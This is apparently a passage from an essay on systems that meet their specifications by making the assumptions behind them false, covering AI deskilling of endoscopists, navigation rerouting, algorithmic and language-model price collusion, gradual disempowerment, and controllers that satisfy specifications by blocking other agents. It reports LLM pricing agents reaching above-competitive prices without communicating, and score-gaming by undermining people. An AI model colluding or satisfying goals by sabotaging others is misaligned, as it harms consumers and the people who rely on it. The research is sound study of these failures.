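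Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The distinction makes no difference to a patient examined on a day without the software, but it matters to a hospital that wants to know how long the problem would last if it removed the software.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which does not require a laboratory test. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before the software was introduced, 26.7 with it and 27.2 after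 its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with the software and fell to 36.3 after its removal. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

The Norwegian and Polish results are compatible because the doctors were in different situations. The Polish doctors alternated between working with the software and without it, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to rely on the software, since they did no better with it. The Norwegian study is also limited because some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved with practice over two years, which would hide a loss.

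A three-year study of 53 doctors also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided examinations, while the others showed no significant change. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one.

The Polish study is therefore reason to doubt the assumption, but not enough to reject it. The doubt is greatest for a hospital whose software fails for an afternoon, because its doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without help. The evidence from Norway is more reassuring for a hospital that permanently stops using the software.

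### Streets that were quick because they were quiet

Navigation apps recommend routes based on current traffic. When a motorway is slow, the quickest route may run along a residential street, and the app will send drivers that way. The added traffic can invalidate both the app's assumption that the street will still be quick when the drivers get there and the street planners' assumption that it would carry mostly local traffic.

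*Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) lists noise, pollution, traffic jams and worn road surfaces as consequences of traffic that nobody anticipated when deciding what the roads were for. It cites 2017 press reports of the problem but gives no measurements.

*POTs* (2018), which examines what outsiders can do about the harmful effects of such systems, shows how abruptly the change could happen. It models Leonia, a town beside a highway in New Jersey. Driving through the town takes 4 minutes. In the model, the navigation app Waze sends nobody through Leonia until the highway section takes longer than that, and then it starts sending its users through. If the town could slow its own streets to add up to 75 per cent to the driving time, it would keep the traffic out until the average speed on the highway fell to 19 miles an hour. The cars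 kept out of Leonia would probably go through some other town.

*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) simulated traffic across the San Francisco Bay Area. When every vehicle could be rerouted, 7,000 kilometres of local road carried more traffic in the morning peak. On three quarters of that length, the increase was fewer than six vehicles, which residents would hardly notice. But 110 of the 440 kilometres of congested road were local roads that became congested because of the rerouting. The harm was concentrated on a small part of the network, so an average over all local roads would largely hide it.

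The effect of navigation apps on traffic also depends on how many people use them. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) fed recommendations from Google Maps, TomTom and two other services into a traffic simulation. As more drivers followed the recommendations, routes became concentrated on fewer roads. In heavy traffic, the services cut carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but as use spread, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase. An engineer who tested an app on a few hundred cars could correctly find that it did not change traffic conditions, but the finding would not hold for a few hundred thousand cars.

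*Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026), by contrast, simulated the Swiss village of Schattdorf and found that rerouting vehicles lowered the level of nitrogen dioxide, an exhaust pollutant, at people's homes. Rerouting 5 per cent of vehicles in every six minutes, the lowest share simulated, produced most of the reduction. The result comes from a single run, in a village chosen because it has several parallel routes.

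All these figures come from models, so the evidence is weaker than for the endoscopists. A field study would need traffic counts from the same streets before and after the apps became popular, and from similar streets where few drivers used them. It would also have to rule out the older explanation that drivers who know the area take back streets when main roads fill up, even without an app. The simulations make it plausible that navigation apps changed the use of some residential streets, but they do not establish how much of the extra traffic on any given street is due to an app.

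### Petrol stations that price by software

Competition law generally forbids firms to agree on prices, but it lets each firm independently charge a high price. The law therefore protects customers only if firms without an agreement try to undercut each other. The satisfaction argument for the law relies on this assumption, but the satisfaction argument for a firm's pricing software does not. The software can increase a petrol station's profit, as the station requires, while making the law's assumption false.

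In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, so that drivers can find the cheapest petrol. Pricing software can use the same data to track rival stations' prices continuously.

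Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. In a summary of the study, team members Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that the researchers looked for sudden changes in measures of a station's pricing, such as how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to the weather and the oil price. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017.

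Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with a good manager might both adopt the software and earn more. The researchers therefore estimated the effect from adoption encouraged by a brand's headquarters, using the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of that encouragement. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 per cent.

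Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. This suggests that competition weakened, because software that simply predicted demand better should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40 per cent.

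In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software, which fits programs that need time to learn. By then, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, though it was no quicker to follow a price rise.

A simplified example shows why fast responses discourage price cuts. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €100 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 500 litres an hour from the other. It now sells 1,500 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earns €120. When the other station matches the cut, each sells 1,000 litres an hour at 8 cents and earns €80. If matching takes a day, the first station earns extra profit for that day, but if it takes a few minutes,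 the station earns less than before the cut almost from the start. A program that tries out prices and keeps those that earn the most will then learn not to cut, even if the firms never communicate.

The researchers may have misclassified stations, and brands that promoted the software may also have changed their pricing in other ways at the same time. The estimates changed between versions. The 2021 draft classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 per cent, though the pattern of which markets were affected stayed the same. The researchers also could not see whether competing stations used the same program. If they did, its supplier might have coordinated them, which is a different mechanism from separate programs learning about each other. The researchers report no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software firm.

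As far as anyone knows, each station still decided its own prices and made no agreement with the others, which is all the law requires. But the assumption that firms deciding separately will compete seems to have failed.

### Language models that set prices

Older pricing programs need long training in each market, while a language model can set prices as soon as someone gives it instructions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment in which two language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models could see past prices and their own sales and profits, but they could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with a rival.

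Across 300 rounds, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. The instructions differed only slightly, but agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit charged more than agents whose instructions pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. Together, the agents that charged more earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, a newer model from OpenAI.

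The agents wrote down plans for the next round, some of which warned against starting a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the German data, because researchers cannot rerun a real petrol market with one thing changed. However, it comes from a simulated market with two sellers.

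In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether high prices persist when sellers differ, as real firms usually do. They built agents on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public, and made some of them patient by instructing them to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
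| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Based on these figures, the law's assumption is most reliable in markets with many sellers or with sellers that plan and observe differently. A difference in model size did not make it more reliable, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

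The way a firm connects the model to its market also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. In such a market, most conventional learning programs end up charging close to cost. Language models that set a price every round after reading the full price history could keep prices high against each other. When the models instead read a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, competition pushed prices towards cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an authority cannot audit such agents by examining only the model and its instructions. A firm also cannot tell from its own agent alone whether the market will stay competitive, because the result depends on how its rivals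 set up theirs.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) partly reproduced the results of Fish and colleagues with a different model and then tested three remedies. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level, so instructions alone may not be enough. Making the agents expect to pay damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the strongest effect.

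All four of these studies are laboratory experiments. Airlines and online marketplaces have begun to use language models in pricing, but Keppo and colleagues note that this is too recent for large-scale public data to be available. The evidence that deployed software has weakened competition still comes mainly from the German petrol market.

### The argument that institutions serve people because they need them

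In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar worry to society as a whole. Their argument is about what could happen, and they do not measure anything that has already happened.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people have formal means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A state depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, and a firm depends on its workers and customers, so neither can treat people too badly without harming itself. They argue that AI that can do people's work more cheaply would remove much of this dependence, and that governments and firms that kept relying on people would be at a disadvantage against those that did not.

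They expect the formal controls to weaken as well. A government has a reason to respect elections when workers can strike or when it needs them to carry out an unpopular order. Changes in one area would also affect others. For instance, firms that no longer need workers might use their wealth to influence politics. The process might become impossible to reverse, even if no AI system disobeyed anybody or tried to seize power.

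Designers almost never write down the domain assumption that an institution needs the people it serves. Someone automating a tax office, for example, may take for granted that a government that neglected its citizens would soon run short of money. Automating one office does not make that false. Only thousands of such projects together could, and the designers of each would have correctly judged its own effect negligible. Navigation apps create a similar problem on residential streets, where each rerouted car adds little traffic but many together cause congestion, although a town can respond by closing a street.

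One reply is that formal rights do not depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners and children do little paid work, yet many states spend heavily on them. This shows that institutions do not serve people only because they need their work. But it is weaker evidence about a society that needs hardly anyone's work, because pensioners can vote and have savings from their working lives, and children have parents who work.

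Kulveit and colleagues make a closer comparison, to countries that depend on oil. A government with oil revenue needs less from its taxpayers, and some such governments have been notably unaccountable. Norway is a counterexample, since it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it already had strong institutions when the oil was found, so its experience mainly supports the view that good institutions can survive if they are in place first. Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms accountability in general.

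Another reply is that AI could strengthen people's position. If each person had an AI system that faithfully served their interests, it could monitor governments, explain proposed laws and help people organise. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on machines disobeying people, so they have to explain why people with such good advice would let their influence decline. The best answer is that knowing about a problem does not give anyone the power to stop it. A worker may understand that automation weakens workers' bargaining position and still be unable to prevent an employer from automating. Whether governments could prevent it together depends on how long voters keep enough influence to make them act.

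The disagreement is therefore about whether formal controls can outlast the dependence that supports them. The pricing studies cannot settle this, but they give a small example of a rule that protected people less once the behaviour it relied on had changed, even though nobody had broken or repealed it.

### Side effects and means

In two of the measured cases, people had predicted the general kind of change. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned in 2019 that doctors might lose skills, two years before the Polish centres installed their software. Legal scholars warned about pricing programs in 2015, two years before such programs spread through German petrol stations. The traffic problem follows from how navigation apps work, since an app that always picks the quickest route will send drivers down a side street as soon as the main road is slower.

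Nobody could have worked out in advance how large the changes would be or where they would occur. An engineer could not have told from the warning about doctors whether the loss would outlast the software, or from the warning about prices that a single adopter in a small market would make no difference. The engineer could have listed all these assumptions as doubtful before installation but would have needed measurements to decide what to do about them.

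The cases differ more in whether the change helped the system achieve its objective. One test is whether the system would have done worse if the fact had stayed true. Detection software would have found at least as many adenomas if doctors had remained as skilled at working without it, so any loss of skill was a side effect. A navigation app would have done better if the side streets had stayed empty, so that change was a side effect that worked against the app's purpose.

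Pricing software, by contrast, earns more when its rivals stop undercutting it. In some of the markets that Bichler and colleagues simulated, one agent kept its price high, which gave the other room to charge more too, and then briefly cut its own price to win customers. The agent profited partly through the change in its rival's behaviour. The German data are consistent with similar behaviour, but they do not show what the stations' programs were calculating.

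Whether a change is a side effect or a means also depends on how developers define success. The trials measure the difference between doctors' results with the detection software and without it. If a developer trained the software to maximise that difference, it could improve its score by making doctors worse when they work alone. The loss of skill that is a side effect in the Polish centres would then be a means of raising the score, and the better the training worked, the less the hospital could rely on its doctors as a fallback.

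## Satisfying a specification by making its assumptions false

A careful developer would notice a score that rewards software for making doctors worse, but a specification can have the same effect while looking reasonable. Suppose a machine must bring about R if W holds. It complies whenever R is true, but also whenever W is false. Vacuous satisfaction means meeting "if W then R" by making W false.

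Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give the example of a football coach who promises the team's owners a win, on the assumption that none of the players gets injured during the match. The coach can keep this promise by working hard at winning, or by injuring one of the players in the last few minutes. (They add that two Italian coaches did attack their own players in 2012 and 2013, most likely for other reasons.)

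| W: no player is injured | R: the team wins | "If W then R" |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | True |
| False | False | True |

The coach breaks the promise only in the second row, where the team is fit but loses. A coach who is about to lose with a fit team can injure a player and so move to the fourth row, where the team still loses but is no longer fit, and the promise is kept.

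Under "if W then R", the other three rows are equally good. Bloem and colleagues suggest a different ranking for a machine that should cooperate with its surroundings, from best to worst: both W and R are true, only R is true, only W is true, and neither is true. On this ranking, the coach's foul changes the result from second worst to worst.

W can also become false without the machine causing it. An air traffic system might have to meet its deadlines only if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the system could stop serving all of them and still satisfy "if W then R". That would be a bad design, but unlike the coach, which caused the injury, the system did not cause the extra plane to arrive.

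People who design a machine's behaviour by hand rarely produce such solutions because they know what the customer wants, whereas a program that searches for a machine has only the formula to go by.

### Controllers that win by blocking

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a logical formula, usually one of the form "if W then R". The synthesis program treats the controller and the environment as opponents in an endless game. They take turns to move, and the controller wins if the whole infinite run satisfies the formula. The program looks for a strategy that wins against everything the environment could do, and turns it into a controller. (Researchers in this field call R the guarantee, and it may concern the machine's own outputs as well as the world around it.)

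Bloem and colleagues show what can go wrong using just two signals, a request r from the environment and a grant g from the machine:

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r until g))) → G(r → X g)

Here G means "at every step", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". The left side, W, has two parts: the environment makes infinitely many requests, and after each request it makes no other until it gets a grant. The right side, R, requires the machine to grant every request at the next step.

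A machine that never grants anything makes W false in every possible run. If the environment never makes a request, the first part of W is false. If it makes one request and waits for the grant, it waits forever, so it does not make infinitely many requests and the first part is again false. If it makes a second request while the first is still ungranted, the second part is false. The machine therefore satisfies the formula by doing nothing. A machine that grants each request promptly also satisfies it, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either machine.

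Synthesis tools do produce machines that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a maze of three columns and two rows, which a robot shares with another robot it does not control.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Goal of the robot | Passage | Goal of the other robot |
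| Lower row | Start and goal of the other robot | Passage | Start and goal of the robot |

Walls separate the two rows except in the middle column, so both robots have to use that column to change rows. They can't occupy the same cell. The requirement is that the controlled robot visits both its goals infinitely often. No controller could guarantee this if the other robot might stay in the middle column forever, so the designers assume that the other robot also visits both its goals infinitely often.

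A sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has gone up, move into the lower middle cell, wait again until the other robot reaches its upper goal, and then go up and across. The way back works similarly. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, an existing synthesis tool, it produced a strategy that blocks the other robot at the first opportunity. If the other robot goes up, the robot moves into the lower left cell and stays there forever. If the other robot does not move at first, the robot parks in the passage instead. In both cases the other robot can no longer keep visiting its two goals, so W is false and the robot never has to reach its own upper goal.

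The blocking strategy is also much simpler, needing 10 internal states where the cooperative strategy that Majumdar and colleagues computed needs 46. In a maze with 20 rows, blocking needs 64 states and cooperating needs 5,799. The standard algorithm produced a strategy that blocked the other robot in all five mazes of this kind that they tried. A search that favours small controllers would presumably favour blocking even more strongly.

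The same thing has happened with a physical robot. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped at a station and never moved again. The researchers could trace each of the controller's steps to the part of the specification that explained it, and found that by standing still, the forklift kept the environment from meeting one of the specification's assumptions.

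Bloem and colleagues accept that a designer may intend blocking when the environment really is an opponent. For example, the designers of a burglar alarm may assume that burglars will keep coming back, but it is fine if the alarm scares them off and makes that assumption false. The customer usually wants assumptions about nurses, motorists and competing petrol stations to stay true, so an engineer needs some way to specify which facts the machine must not change.

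### Consistency conditions in the classical model

Gunter and colleagues' reference model of 2000, which uses the patient monitor as its example, already contained conditions against this kind of solution. The model separates the program P from the computer M that runs it. Write h for the environment's events that the machine cannot see, v for those it can see, and c for the events the machine controls, with each letter standing for a whole history of events. In slightly simplified notation, the first condition is

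∀ h, v, c: W ∧ M ∧ P ⇒ R

In every history that fits the facts, the computer and the program, the requirement holds. However, this is also true if no history fits all three. Facts that contradict each other would have that result, so the model adds a second condition:

∃ h, v, c: W

At least one history must fit the facts. This still leaves open the possibility that the facts are consistent among themselves but the program contradicts them. The third condition deals with that:

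∀ v: (∃ h, c: W) ⇒ (∃ c: M ∧ P) ∧ (∀ c: M ∧ P ⇒ ∃ h: W)

For any visible behaviour of the environment that the facts allow, the program must have some response, and every response it can give must still allow the facts to hold.

Engineers write the specification before the program exists, so Gunter and colleagues place the same condition on the specification, in what is the fifth formula of their model:

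∀ v: (∃ h, c: W) ⇒ (∃ c: S) ∧ (∀ c: S ⇒ ∃ h: W)

This condition rejects the machine that never grants a request. Suppose the environment makes a request at every step. The facts allow this, because the requests follow the rules if each one is granted at the next step. But if S is "never grant", the same requests break the rule against asking again too soon, and no hidden event can fix that. The last part of the condition is then false, so "never grant" is not an acceptable specification. It would have passed the satisfaction argument, because anything follows from W and S when they contradict each other.

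Taken literally, though, the condition also rejects the zoo's turnstile. A push by someone who has not paid is a visible event, and the facts allow it if the lock is off. But the turnstile's specification keeps the lock on, and the push then contradicts the fact that nobody can push a locked barrier. The engineer can avoid this by treating the attempt to push as the visible event, because the turnstile cannot stop anyone from trying. The condition therefore works best when engineers describe the environment by events that the machine cannot prevent.

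The maze is harder to describe in this way. The other robot chooses its route based on where the first robot is, and a condition on fixed histories can't account for that. A route that would work with one controller may be blocked by another, even if both controllers leave the other robot a way through. Later definitions are instead based on what the environment can still do at each point, given what has happened so far.

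### Keeping the guarantee one step longer

Computer scientists who study programs that run at the same time found the problem independently. Each program relies on the others, so a natural specification for it is "if W then R", where W describes how the others behave and R is what the program guarantees. Leslie Lamport, in a note on *Composing Specifications* (Lamport and Abadi, 1993), points out that this specification allows runs in which the program breaks R first and the others break W later.

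*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) therefore replaces "if... then" with a stronger connection. The machine must still satisfy "if W then R" over the whole run. In addition, for every n, if the environment has satisfied W for the first n states, the machine must have satisfied R for the first n + 1. R must hold at least one step longer than W, so the machine cannot break R now and rely on a later failure of W to excuse it.

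This is enough to exclude the machine that never grants. Suppose the first request comes at step 1, so R requires a grant at step 2. The environment has broken no rule at step 1, so the machine must still satisfy R at step 2, but it fails to because it doesn't grant the request.

Bloem and colleagues then change the guarantee so that the machine must grant each request eventually instead of at the next step. A machine that never grants anything now satisfies the specification again, because a grant could always come at the next step, so at no step has the machine definitely broken its guarantee. The environment must either repeat its request too soon or stop making requests, and both make W false. Bloem and colleagues make this point about a similar rule built into many synthesis tools, under which the machine must obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own.

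One version of the guarantee is a safety property and the other is a liveness property. A safety property, such as "the lights never show green in two crossing directions", can become false only at a particular moment. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually. Abadi and Lamport describe failures of liveness as "sins of omission", and no finite record can show that one has occurred.

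They illustrate the difference with two programs, each of which keeps copying the other's variable into its own. Both variables start at 0. Suppose first that each program must keep its variable at 0 as long as the other does. The first program to change its variable would break its guarantee while its assumption still held, so both variables must stay at 0. Now suppose each program must eventually set its variable to 1, provided that the other eventually does. The programs go on copying zeros forever, and both meet their specifications because neither program's assumption comes true. Two government departments that each promise to act once the other has acted could likewise keep their promises without ever acting.

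The stronger connection also relies on an assumption about the environment that may not hold for a capable machine. Abadi and Lamport argue that this connection permits exactly the same machines as plain "if W then R", and they prefer it only because it leads to simpler proofs. They reason that a machine could exploit the weaker form only if it could tell in advance that the environment was going to break W. They rule this out because "a system does not control its environment".

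This is reasonable for the main example, a memory buffer that passes numbers from one component to another, but it is not true of the robot in the maze, which can predict that the other robot will miss its goals because the first is blocking its way. For a machine with that ability, the two forms permit different behaviour, and the stronger one gives real protection as long as R is a safety property.

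### Leaving the environment able to do its part

For requirements that something must eventually happen, researchers have tried directly restricting what the machine may do to W. *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) applies Jackson's distinction between facts and requirements to a factory.

D'Ippolito and colleagues describe a factory in which a robot arm moves products between an in tray, an oven, a drill, a press and an out tray. Type A products need the oven, then the drill, then the press. Type B products need the drill, then the press, then the oven. The factory must never run the drill and the press at the same time, and it must keep finishing products of both types forever. The synthesis program first reports that no controller can do this, because nothing guarantees a supply of raw products. The researchers therefore add the assumption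 that raw products of both types keep arriving on the in tray, and the program then finds a controller.

In the model, each finished product turns back into a raw one, which keeps the model finite. New raw products can therefore appear only if the robot keeps finishing old ones. A robot that does nothing stops the supply and makes the assumption false, so it counts as correct even though the factory produces nothing.

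They suggest assuming instead that whenever a finished product reaches the out tray, a raw product will eventually appear on the in tray. An idle robot puts nothing on the out tray, so this assumption remains true while it is idle. Once the first products have arrived, the robot can therefore no longer satisfy the specification by leaving them on the in tray.

D'Ippolito and colleagues also define the idle robot's fault in general terms. A controller is assumption-preserving if it never takes away the environment's ability to fulfil W. More exactly, the condition applies at every point that a run under the controller can reach. If the environment by itself could continue from that point in a way that makes W true and respects the machine's safety rules, then some continuation under the controller must also make W true. The idle robot fails this test at the start.

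A weaker notion is the best-effort controller, which may leave the environment unable to fulfil W only if no other correct controller could have kept it able to do so from the same point. Every assumption-preserving controller is a best-effort controller, but the reverse does not hold.

A small example shows the difference. The controller first chooses between two branches. On the first, the environment can fulfil W and the controller can achieve its goals. On the second, the environment could still fulfil W, but the controller can no longer achieve its goals, so a correct controller has to stop the environment from fulfilling W.

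| Controller | Best-effort? | Assumption-preserving? |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the second branch and blocks | No | No |
| Always takes the first branch | Yes | Yes |
| May take either branch | Yes | No |

The third controller is a best-effort controller because, once it is on the second branch, every other correct controller would also have to block. The definition does not penalise it for taking that branch. This is a serious gap for a machine that affects people, because a company's software could put itself in a position where it can comply only by undermining someone's work, and still count as best-effort.

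D'Ippolito and colleagues also give a way to check W before anyone looks for a controller. The check keeps W and the model of the environment but replaces the goals with something impossible, so a controller can satisfy the specification only by making W false. If the synthesis program finds no such controller from any state of the environment, W is compatible with the environment, and every controller that solves the original problem will be assumption-preserving.

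Compatibility is a weaker condition than invariance. An invariant fact holds whatever the machine does. A compatible assumption may turn out to be false, but the machine alone cannot make it false. Compatibility suits assumptions about what other agents will do, since even a harmless machine cannot guarantee that another robot will set off towards its goal.

Even so, Bloem and colleagues consider compatibility a rather strong condition. The maze does not meet it because the robot can block the passage, even though a considerate strategy exists. Majumdar and colleagues also tried a version of the maze in which the other robot can move two cells at a time and jump over the first. The first robot then cannot block it, and the standard algorithm produces sensible strategies. But designers who cannot give a real robot this ability need a way to find the considerate strategy in the original maze.

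### Building the restriction into the search

Majumdar and colleagues search only among strategies they call non-conflicting. At every point of every run such a strategy allows, the environment must have some way to continue that meets its liveness assumptions. The robot may wait, and may get in the other robot's way for a time, but it must always leave the other robot a route to its goals.

They also show that this restriction cannot be expressed as a property of single runs. Suppose someone watches the maze forever and the other robot never reaches its goals. It may have been free to go there and never gone, or the first robot may have been ready to block it whenever it tried. The run can be the same in both cases, which differ in what would have happened if the other robot had moved differently. A formula like "if W then R" is evaluated on one run at a time, so rewording it cannot capture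 the restriction. For the same reason, an engineer who has only a log of what a machine did may be unable to tell whether the machine prevented W or W failed by itself.

The restriction therefore has to go into the search algorithm. The standard algorithm works with sets of positions in the game and repeats its calculations until it reaches a fixed point, where the sets stop changing. For a single goal and a single assumption, the winning positions are

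νZ. μY. νX. (G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (Ā ∩ Pre(X))

Here G is the set of goal positions, and Ā is the set of positions in which the environment has not just met its assumption. Pre(Z) is the set of positions from which the controller can make sure that the next position is in Z. The symbol ν stands for the largest fixed point and μ for the smallest. A position is winning in three cases, which correspond to the three parts of the formula:

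1. The controller has reached its goal and can go on winning from there.
2. The controller can force the game one stage closer to the goal.
3. The controller can keep the game in positions where the environment has not met its assumption.

The third case is meant to let a controller wait for an environment that has not done its part yet. But it also covers a controller that stops the environment from doing its part, so it allows the blocking robot.

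Majumdar and colleagues change the third part and add a fourth fixed point inside the other three:

νZ. μY. νX. μV. (G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (Ā ∩ CondPre(V, X ∩ Ā))

A position is in CondPre(V, X ∩ Ā) if some possible next move leads into V, and the controller can make sure the next position is either in V or in X ∩ Ā. The set V starts from positions where the controller can make progress and grows backwards one move at a time. A waiting position now counts as winning only if some series of moves leads out of waiting and towards the goal. No such series exists from the cell where the robot parks forever, so the algorithm drops that strategy.

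The new algorithm's extra fixed point does not change how fast the number of steps grows in the worst case, provided the algorithm handles whole sets of positions at once. For d alternating fixed points over n positions, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to the power d/2, with the exponent rounded up, so three and four fixed points both give n². Majumdar and colleagues say that the theoretical running time is worse if the program goes through the positions one by one.

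The considerate strategies took about ten times as long to compute. For the maze with 20 rows, the standard algorithm needed 21 seconds and the new one needed 201. The extra time is worthwhile if the standard algorithm produces a robot that parks in a corner.

The algorithm guarantees a non-conflicting strategy only if the controller cannot keep reaching its goals while the assumption fails. If the controller can do this, Majumdar and colleagues add the assumption to its goals, which is a simple case of making an assumption a requirement.

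Other methods design the environment's behaviour together with the machine's. Of those that Bloem and colleagues review, some produce a controller that works only with one particular environment, and others assume that every participant will follow the strategy proposed for it as long as it has nothing to gain by changing. These methods could suit a system in which one company builds all the components. A hospital cannot design its nurses' behaviour in this way, so for machines that work among people, non-conflicting strategies have the advantage of leaving the environment's choices open.

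### How common the fault is

Researchers call a specification non-well-separated if a machine could satisfy it by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) checked 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation was a common problem. In a GR(1) specification, the assumptions and guarantees both consist of rules for every step and conditions that must hold infinitely often. The maze and the factory specifications are also of this type.

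Their result measures how often the loophole exists, not how often a controller uses it. A synthesis program may by luck find a well-behaved controller for a faulty specification. The mazes suggest that nobody should count on this, but they are a single family of puzzles that Majumdar and colleagues built to show the problem.

Engineers now have tools for finding the fault. *Spectra* (2019) describes a specification language whose editor can check for it, compute a strategy by which the machine could force the environment to fail, and highlight a smallest set of assumptions responsible. The highlighting is probably the most useful to an engineer, because an assumption can look harmless until one sees it together with another. In the request-and-grant example, the machine could not force either part of W to fail if that part were the only assumption. If the environment only had to keep making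 requests, it could repeat them freely, and if it only had to avoid repeating a request too soon, it could stop making them.

*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesise "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying any of its assumptions, even where the specification would let them. The paper also offers faster ways to detect specifications that allow such interference, and reports that both methods work well on benchmarks from earlier research. However, a kind controller does not always exist, because some specifications can be satisfied only by preventing the environment from satisfying an assumption.

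The fault is still a practical concern in robotics. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesise supervisors, programs that decide which of a robot's abilities to use next and what to do when one fails. Their test cases include a coffee maker, a simulated robot that moves goods, and a small quadcopter flown indoors. They check each specification in the same way, by setting an impossible goal and testing whether the system can still satisfy the specification.

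Conner and colleagues also inspect every finished controller, because a formula that has a solution may not have a useful one. One way of writing the assumption that a retried action gets a fair chance to succeed allowed the synthesis program to produce controllers that satisfied the formula but entered a cycle from which the robot could never reach its goal. The software refuses to install a controller if the inspection finds such a trap, whereas a failed check of the specification only produces a warning. The inspection detects unreachable goals whatever the cause, so not every trap it finds is a case of vacuous satisfaction. They acknowledge that passing the inspection does not mean a controller is non-conflicting.

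### Influence that the model leaves out

All of these checks work on a model of the environment, and they can find only the influence that somebody has put into it. The robot in the maze blocks the other robot by occupying a cell, and the model includes the rule that two robots cannot share one. If the zoo gives its turnstile a loudspeaker but the engineer keeps the original list of five events, a check will find nothing wrong with a machine that talks paying visitors into going home. (Safety proofs for AI systems face the same difficulty with the models they rest on.)

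A model can also give the environment abilities that the real environment lacks. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a "maximally flexible" environment. In their maze, the considerate robot moves into the lower middle cell after the other robot has gone up, and waits there until the other robot reaches the upper right corner. If the other robot has to return to the lower left to recharge its battery first, the considerate robot blocks its way. The algorithm approves the strategy because the model contains a route to the upper right corner, even though a robot that needs to recharge first cannot take it.

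The definitions have a further weakness that a more detailed map would not remove. They depend on whether W can still hold, and people can nearly always act as assumed. However often the patient monitor buzzes for no reason, the nurses can still stay within earshot, so the monitor is assumption-preserving. It also meets Gunter and colleagues' condition, which requires only that the facts could still hold.

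The software in the bowel clinics, on the roads and at the petrol stations would probably pass as well. Each assumption became less reliable, or may have done, but could still be fulfilled. Doctors could search just as carefully on days without the detection software. Drivers could ignore the app and stay on the motorway. A petrol station could cut its prices at any time, even if its rival would match the cut within minutes.

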